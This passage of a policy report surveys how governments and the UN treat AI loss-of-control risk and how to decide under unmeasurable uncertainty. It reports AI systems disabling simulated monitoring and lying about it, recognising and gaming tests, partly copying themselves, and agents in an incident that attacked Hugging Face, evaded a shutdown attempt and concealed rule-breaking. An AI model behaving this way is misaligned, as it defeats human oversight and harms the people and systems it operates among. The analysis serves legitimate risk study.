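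The contributors disagree with one another a good deal. Sayash Kapoor, who thinks AI is a normal technology, was one of the writers. His co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The governments wanted evidence rather than advice, so the report recommends no policies.

### What the International AI Safety Report found

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI that misbehaves but is shut down the same day would not count. The definition also mostly excludes gradual disempowerment, which Bengio and colleagues call "passive" loss of control and discuss in part elsewhere.

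They think an AI would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and that people would have to put it somewhere it could do damage. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to copy itself, for example, while an agent that can rent computers and spend money has many.

The report lists seven relevant abilities, including persuading people and predicting what they think. The evidence on five of them was mixed in late 2025 (the table combines deception with evading oversight):

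| Ability | What AI systems could do by late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Carrying out long plans | Reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, but lose track on longer ones |
| Deceiving people and evading oversight | Switch off simulated monitoring in laboratory tests and make false statements about it afterwards |
| Recognising tests | Often tell that they were being evaluated |
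| Copying themselves | Complete some of the steps, but not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers |

To escape human control permanently, an AI would have to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not do this.

Their evidence stops before December 2025, so they could not consider the attack on Hugging Face, and some of their statements are now out of date. They wrote that agents often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, but in July OpenAI's agents worked around obstacles for days. They also wrote that the length of task agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the length would have grown from half an hour to roughly an hour and a half by the end of 2026. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more. "Often"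 is a lower standard than "reliably", but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The report's main conclusion has held up better. The agents at Hugging Face could not keep running once OpenAI's computers stopped running them, so nobody lost control of them in the report's sense.

The experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report gives no probability of its own.

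### Britain

The same summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, which the European Union and 28 countries signed, including the United States and China. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named "unintended issues of control" as one possible source. The declaration committed the signatories to cooperate on research and to keep meeting, but it placed no duties on companies.

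Britain also set up the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The institute tests directly for some of the abilities in the table. In 2025 it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o tasks that an AI would have to complete to copy itself onto new computers. Bengio and colleagues report that both models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the others. More recently, besides its hacking tests, the institute has used simulations to see whether models take harmful actions that nobody authorised.

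In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful AI, but they still give the institute their models voluntarily. This safeguard is fragile if another country's government can interrupt it by asking them to stop. Linford (2026), in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*, relays a report that the American government had asked companies to withhold new models from the institute, then dropped the request in October.

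UK ministers have sounded less worried than the government's own testers. In his foreword to the International AI Safety Report, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, mentions security, opportunity and growth but not loss of control. The foreword is short, so it is weak evidence of what the government believes, and by October the government was calling for outside checks on AI. In early December, the institute warned policymakers that methods for monitoring models were improving too slowly to keep up with the models, according to a summary on the *AI safety* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI.

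### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in writing the worry into law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which Bengio and colleagues explain as "risks of large-scale harm". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, so the European rules would cover more models. An introductory passage of the AI Act repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about issues of control and adds the danger of models copying themselves or training other models.

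The European Commission published the details in a code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess every model it covers for four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include deception, resistance to having goals changed, and power-seeking, ideas that Omohundro and Bostrom made central to the argument about takeover.

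In practice, a company that signs has to do four main things:

1. Write a safety framework that sets out how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level.
2. Test each model for the four risks, in most cases with the help of outside evaluators.
3. Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks when it releases the model.
4. Report serious incidents, within five days if the incident is a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

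Signing is voluntary, but Meta, which refused to sign, still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

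The rules still let each company decide how much risk of losing control is acceptable. One company might therefore release a model after testing it, while another holds back an equally dangerous one.

The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it probably did not cover most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were copies of an internal model. If a public model carried out a similar attack, the code's five-day rule could apply even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's rule on losing control of a model applies only if someone is killed or injured.

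### China

China's main statement on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the country's internet regulator released in September 2025. The first version, released a year earlier, had already warned, more plainly than almost any other official document, that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an appendix on trustworthy AI in the second version of China's framework. The appendix begins with human control and says people should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. The framework also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures have the same weaknesses as the kill switch proposed in Congress.

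The framework also uses "loss of control" to mean dangerous knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons reaching terrorists. Counting how often Chinese documents use the phrase could therefore overstate how much they discuss runaway AI.

The framework isn't binding, and it covers nearly 30 risks. Sheehan and Singer say that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, but they expect it to turn guidance into standards faster than the United States would. Ten days after releasing the framework, the standards body invited organisations to help draft a formal system for grading AI risks. The grades would depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

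Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is in China, even though it came with an official English translation. China released it during a domestic cybersecurity week and took a different AI initiative to the United Nations the week after. Sheehan and Singer also point out that the Communist Party has its own reason to worry, because an AI that escaped human control would escape the party's control too.

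Official interest has continued since then. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but contains no instructions for developers on loss of control. In September the state news agency Xinhua published *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), a straightforward account of a UN warning about OpenAI's agents. State media can evidently discuss the subject, though the article does not give the Chinese government's opinion.

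Chinese institutes test models as well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites safety tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a risk management framework that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI updated in July. But Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating the most serious risks lagged behind America's, and that the Chinese government still gave more weight to developing AI than to its dangers.

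### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members, including two each from the United States and China, come from every region and serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. In its first report, in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and that people lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

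The panel's second publication, in September, was about Hugging Face. The United Nations press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, as saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are nearly the same three factors as in the International AI Safety Report.

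The panel accepted that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training can give agents their own goals and lead them to knowingly break safety rules and hide it. Better security would not solve that problem if future agents could understand the safeguards and plan around them.

The panel defines loss of control more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. OpenAI did stop its agents, but only after an earlier attempt had failed to keep them from communicating. Because the panel's definition includes the word "reliably", someone could argue that the company briefly lost control by that definition, though not by the report's. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*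 calls the incident only a warning of one possible route to loss of control, and doesn't estimate how likely a severe case is or how soon one could happen.

Bengio uses stronger language when he speaks for himself. Two days after the panel published its findings, he told the Security Council that the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human" and that the council faced an unprecedented threat (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He had recently told a reporter that humanity was "losing control" of AI (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The same article reports that Canada and Germany have given CAN$300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI.

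The two bodies describe the problem in similar terms, but their agreement is less impressive than it looks because the same man leads one and co-leads the other. Still, dozens of other experts had to accept the wording, and both documents are more cautious than his own statements.

The panel can't tell governments or companies what to do, but some countries want the UN to have more power. *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) relays a report that 20 countries and the EU have asked for a watchdog that could verify whether countries and companies follow agreed rules. Neither the United States nor China joined them. Since American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models, a watchdog without those two countries would have few leading models to inspect.

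### Who names the risk, tests for it and makes rules about it?

| | Names loss of control? | Tests for it? | Binding duty on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, since the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 | Yes, a government institute tests models that companies provide | No |
| European Union | Yes, as one of four systemic risks in the code of practice | Yes, companies must test, usually with outside evaluators | Yes, for models on the European market |
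| China | Yes, in both versions of its framework | Some, by research institutes | None specific to loss of control |
| United Nations | Yes, in both of its panel's publications | No, the panel reviews other people's evidence | No |

Britain has the best testing, with technical staff who can find out what a model does, but it has no power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The EU has the strongest law and can impose large fines, but it relies heavily on tests that companies run or pay for. Combining the two would be stronger than either alone. For example, if British testers found that a model copied itself whenever it could, the European Commission could ask why the developer's own report had not mentioned it.

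Smaller countries can contribute to the research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published by Singapore's AI safety institute, has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. Better tests for this risk would help every government in the table, including those with no relevant laws yet.

### Governments with other priorities

Some officials think that talk of runaway AI distracts from more important matters, though they disagree about what those are. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, wanted more attention to harms that were already happening. The day before the Bletchley summit ended, she asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Her successor, JD Vance, wanted faster growth, and told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI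 future by "hand-wringing about safety".

India mostly prioritizes growth and access. Its national guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "innovation over restraint". In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls safety and security "critical priorities" but ties them closely to inclusion, and asks for fair access to computing power and data.

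This is a reasonable position for a country with few leading AI developers. The UN panel cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. A government outside those two countries can do little on its own to stop an American company from losing control of a model, but it can do a lot to get AI into clinics and schools. It would still suffer if that loss of control happened, so it has reason to want a say in how the United States and China regulate their companies.

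Guterres has tried to speak to both camps. In February he asked for "less hype, less fear" about AI and said the new panel would help make human control "a technical reality", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026).

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) complain in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's account of Hugging Face treats a company's failure as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary legal liability. They are researchers rather than officials, but California takes much the same approach in its lawsuit against OpenAI. A court could hold OpenAI responsible for careless testing even if the panel is right about what training did to the agents.

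## Can policy rest on a risk nobody can measure?

Governments can't settle disagreements about AI takeover by measuring its probability, because there are no past cases to count and researchers have no agreed model of how a takeover would happen. Published estimates range from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). Governments still have to decide what to forbid and how much to spend on the danger, even if they choose to spend nothing.

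Even someone with a model has to choose how to summarise it. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates about a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty is this wide. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1%. The ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected deaths, because nearly all of them come from the worse case.

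### The evidence dilemma

AI changes faster than evidence about its dangers arrives. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

Acting early can go badly. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. An early AI law could fail because its measure of danger becomes outdated. Several laws and bills identify dangerous models by the number of operations used to train them, but developers now also improve models by letting them compute for longer before they answer, and a count of training operations doesn't include that.

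Waiting is also risky, because alignment research and setting up testing institutes take years. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that if AI progress was extremely rapid and models were good at pretending to be aligned, there might not be enough time for this work once the risk became clear.

Companies can also use the demand for evidence to put off regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares today's debate with those over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries did the same. The comparison is fair about the tactic but less so about the evidence. By 1965 researchers had studied large numbers of smokers who had died of lung cancer, whereas there are no past cases of humanity losing control of AI for them to study.

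Casper and his co-authors want the first regulations to produce evidence, and list 15 goals for doing so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that carefully designed policy can speed up the science that later policy will depend on. For example, California requires companies to report serious incidents. These reports may reveal a real danger, and requiring them is a small burden if the danger is imaginary.

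Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms, but would put off addressing some risks until more is known about the AI abilities that would create them, because safeguards are easier to design then and AI does not usually improve in sudden leaps. The delay could be short, though, because AI models quickly went from struggling with the British government's easier hacking test to passing its hardest one.

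### The case against using probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they remark that nobody would accept a forecast of an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years without an explanation. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

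One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, the nearest comparisons are events like the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species. We can learn almost nothing from them about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.

A forecaster could also calculate the probability from a tested model. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable tested model of how AI companies and governments behave.

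That leaves judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's ordinary track record is little evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing reliably that the other was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Averaging many people's guesses doesn't help if they all exaggerate.

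Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a forecaster's hunch is a poor one. For example, if a government banned the release of models that anyone can download and modify, the people who would have benefited could reasonably ask how forecasters arrived at the risk estimate behind the ban.

This is a convincing argument against treating the numbers as measurements. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and one reader replied that the uncertainty applies to that claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people, which is reasonable but doesn't reduce the danger.

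### Ignoring a risk is also a bet

Governments already plan for disasters whose odds they don't know. RAND (2024), a research organisation, assessed six catastrophic risks for the American government: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Geologists can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt by dating old eruptions, but no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody can calculate how often one would happen. Governments still pay for hotlines and inspections to prevent one.

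A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that forecasts can include people's response to the danger. The chance of a large asteroid destroying humanity might be close to zero because we would deflect it, and it would be silly to cancel the deflection programme because the chance is so low. Some of the experts who gave low estimates for AI likewise expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting, so their estimates are not a good argument against acting.

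A rough calculation can show which guesses matter most. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and that a safety programme would cost $1 trillion. The number of lives it could expect to save is:

Lives saved = 8 billion × probability of catastrophe × fraction of the risk removed

| Probability of catastrophe | If the programme removes 10% of the risk | If it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|
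| 10% | 80 million lives, at $12,500 each | 8 million lives, at $125,000 each |
| 1% | 8 million lives, at $125,000 each | 800,000 lives, at $1.25 million each |
| 0.01% | 80,000 lives, at $12.5 million each | 8,000 lives, at $125 million each |
| 0.0001% | 800 lives, at $1.25 billion each | 80 lives, at $12.5 billion each |

American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. By that standard, the programme is a bargain in the first two rows and a waste of money in the last. In the third row, whether it is worth the money depends on how well it works. Doubling the programme's price would only double the cost per life saved, whereas switching from LeCun's risk estimate to Yampolskiy's would change that cost by a factor of 10,000.

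The fraction of the risk that the programme would remove is just as hard to know, and the programme could even increase the risk. If it raised a 1% risk by a tenth, to 1.1%, it would add eight million expected deaths, and the trillion dollars would still be spent.

If a government accepted the $13 million figure and thought the programme would remove 10% of the risk, but rejected the programme as too expensive, it would be acting as if the danger were below about one in 10,000. It might also have other reasons to refuse, such as having no justification it could give voters, but it would still be guessing at the size of the risk.

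This kind of calculation breaks down when the stakes are large enough. Suppose we also count 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future. A programme that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million expected lives. At $13 million per life, the programme would be worth $130 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

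An opponent could also suggest a one-in-a-billion chance that the programme would cause extinction, perhaps by delaying an AI that would have stopped a plague. We can't use evidence to tell such tiny probabilities apart, so the same method could justify the programme or forbid it. This is no reason to dismiss a 1% risk, since people insure their houses against fires less likely than that, but it is hard to know whether the risk is 1% or one in a billion.

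### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that even discussing extinction does damage, because it draws attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and invasions of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate while they call for self-regulation.
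- It helps companies steer discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The other premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of this. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives were also prominent in debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Companies also act on present problems. In 2024 Google took an image generator offline because its pictures were biased and historically wrong. That same year, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. The California example is weaker now, because he signed a law on catastrophic risks in 2025.

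Some experimental evidence supports this doubt. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in America and Britain, in three survey experiments published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislators and regulators, who have limited time and staff.

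Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing racist text from training data may help today's users without making a takeover any less likely. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so he has a stake in the answer. But the distraction argument is at most a reason to protect the budgets of people working on other problems, and has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

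### How would AI kill everyone?

In a study published in 2025, RAND researchers asked how AI could cause extinction instead of how likely it was to do so. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

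Nuclear war was the method least likely to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, if the AI could also reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

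The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: that objective, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. An AI might meet the first condition even if it only wanted the Earth's resources, because it could adopt extinction as a means of getting them.

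Governments can use this approach to decide what to watch, even though it doesn't produce a probability. Inspectors can look for factories making the dangerous gases whether the chance of an AI building one is 1% or one in a million.

The Dutch group Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods. It adds that conquerors rarely have to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that had gained control could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

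The comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI would need some equivalent, such as robots or human followers. Still, the objection is right about a limit of the study. The RAND team tested only for extinction, so its results are little help in judging whether AI could permanently disempower people who remained alive.

### Deciding without a number

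Researchers can also grade the evidence instead of estimating a probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each test measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the event.

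Grades depend on judgement too. Under stricter scoring, six of the eight properties would count only as "speculative", while under more generous scoring two would be "highly plausible". The studies also covered only models available by mid-2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Uuk and his co-authors point out that better evidence may be impossible to obtain responsibly, because researchers shouldn't give a model a real chance to escape just to see whether it would. OpenAI accidentally gave its agents something close to that chance.

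Precaution is the simplest rule for acting on such evidence. Under this rule, governments shouldn't wait for proof before trying to prevent an enormous and irreversible harm. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would be foolish to ignore the danger from superintelligence even if it is probably unfounded. They add that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable, since viruses were once hard to imagine too. But the rule doesn't determine how much to give up for safety, and it could also justify precautions against losing the medicines AI might discover or giving the state too much power.

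A more modest rule is to choose measures that would help in most possible futures. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases, which are all worthwhile even if AI turns out to be harmless. Uuk and colleagues want incident reporting, more realistic tests and independent testers. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests legal protection for researchers and programmes for disclosing problems.

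Governments can also limit what AI systems have access to. According to Uuk and colleagues, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on an AI's permissions, its tools and the setting in which people use it, because these are easier to understand than its inclinations. For example, an agent without access to money can't rent computers, whatever its inclinations.

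Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that are useful even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked whether those measures should also be useful if the risk is high. That test is harder to pass. Incident reports, for example, help after an agent breaks into a company but would be useless after human extinction.

Thresholds are meant to deal with this by committing people in advance to stronger action. A company might promise that if a model can copy itself onto rented computers without help, the company will stop using it until outsiders have approved new safeguards. People can agree on what would count as a warning without agreeing on the chance of a takeover. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing risks as their models improve.

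Such promises depend on good tests and on people keeping their word. Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release was becoming less reliable because models more often recognised tests or exploited loopholes in them. Companies may also release a model when the results are unclear, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A threshold restrains a company only if the company can't easily waive the consequences of crossing it.

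A halt would avoid relying on tests, but it would give up the most benefits. Suppose a ten-year halt would halve the risk of extinction but delay medicines that could have saved five million people. If the risk was 1%, the halt would save 40 million expected lives. If it was 0.1%, the halt would save four million, fewer than the five million lost to the delay. Vermeer rejects a shutdown because people care a great deal about AI's benefits and the catastrophe is so uncertain. Someone who put the risk at 10% could care just as much about the benefits and still favor a halt.

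### When safety measures concentrate power

Strong measures need enforcers. A licensing office could decide which companies survive, and a worldwide halt would require inspectors in data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. In that case, monitoring under a halt might spread from a few hundred buildings to ordinary people's computers.

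Some proposals would put all advanced AI research into one international project, much as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. This would end the race between companies, but whoever controlled the project would control the most powerful technology in the world. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

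A government therefore has to count this danger along with the one it is trying to prevent. If a halt cut the risk of an AI takeover from 5% to 2% but raised the risk of a lasting dictatorship from 1% to 3%, the total would fall only from 6% to 5%. If the halt raised the risk of dictatorship to 5% instead, the total would rise to 7%.

Legislators could reduce the danger by making emergency powers expire unless they voted to renew them, letting companies appeal to the courts, and dividing inspections among several countries. But each vote would give AI companies a chance to lobby for an end to the halt, even if nobody had made their systems safe.
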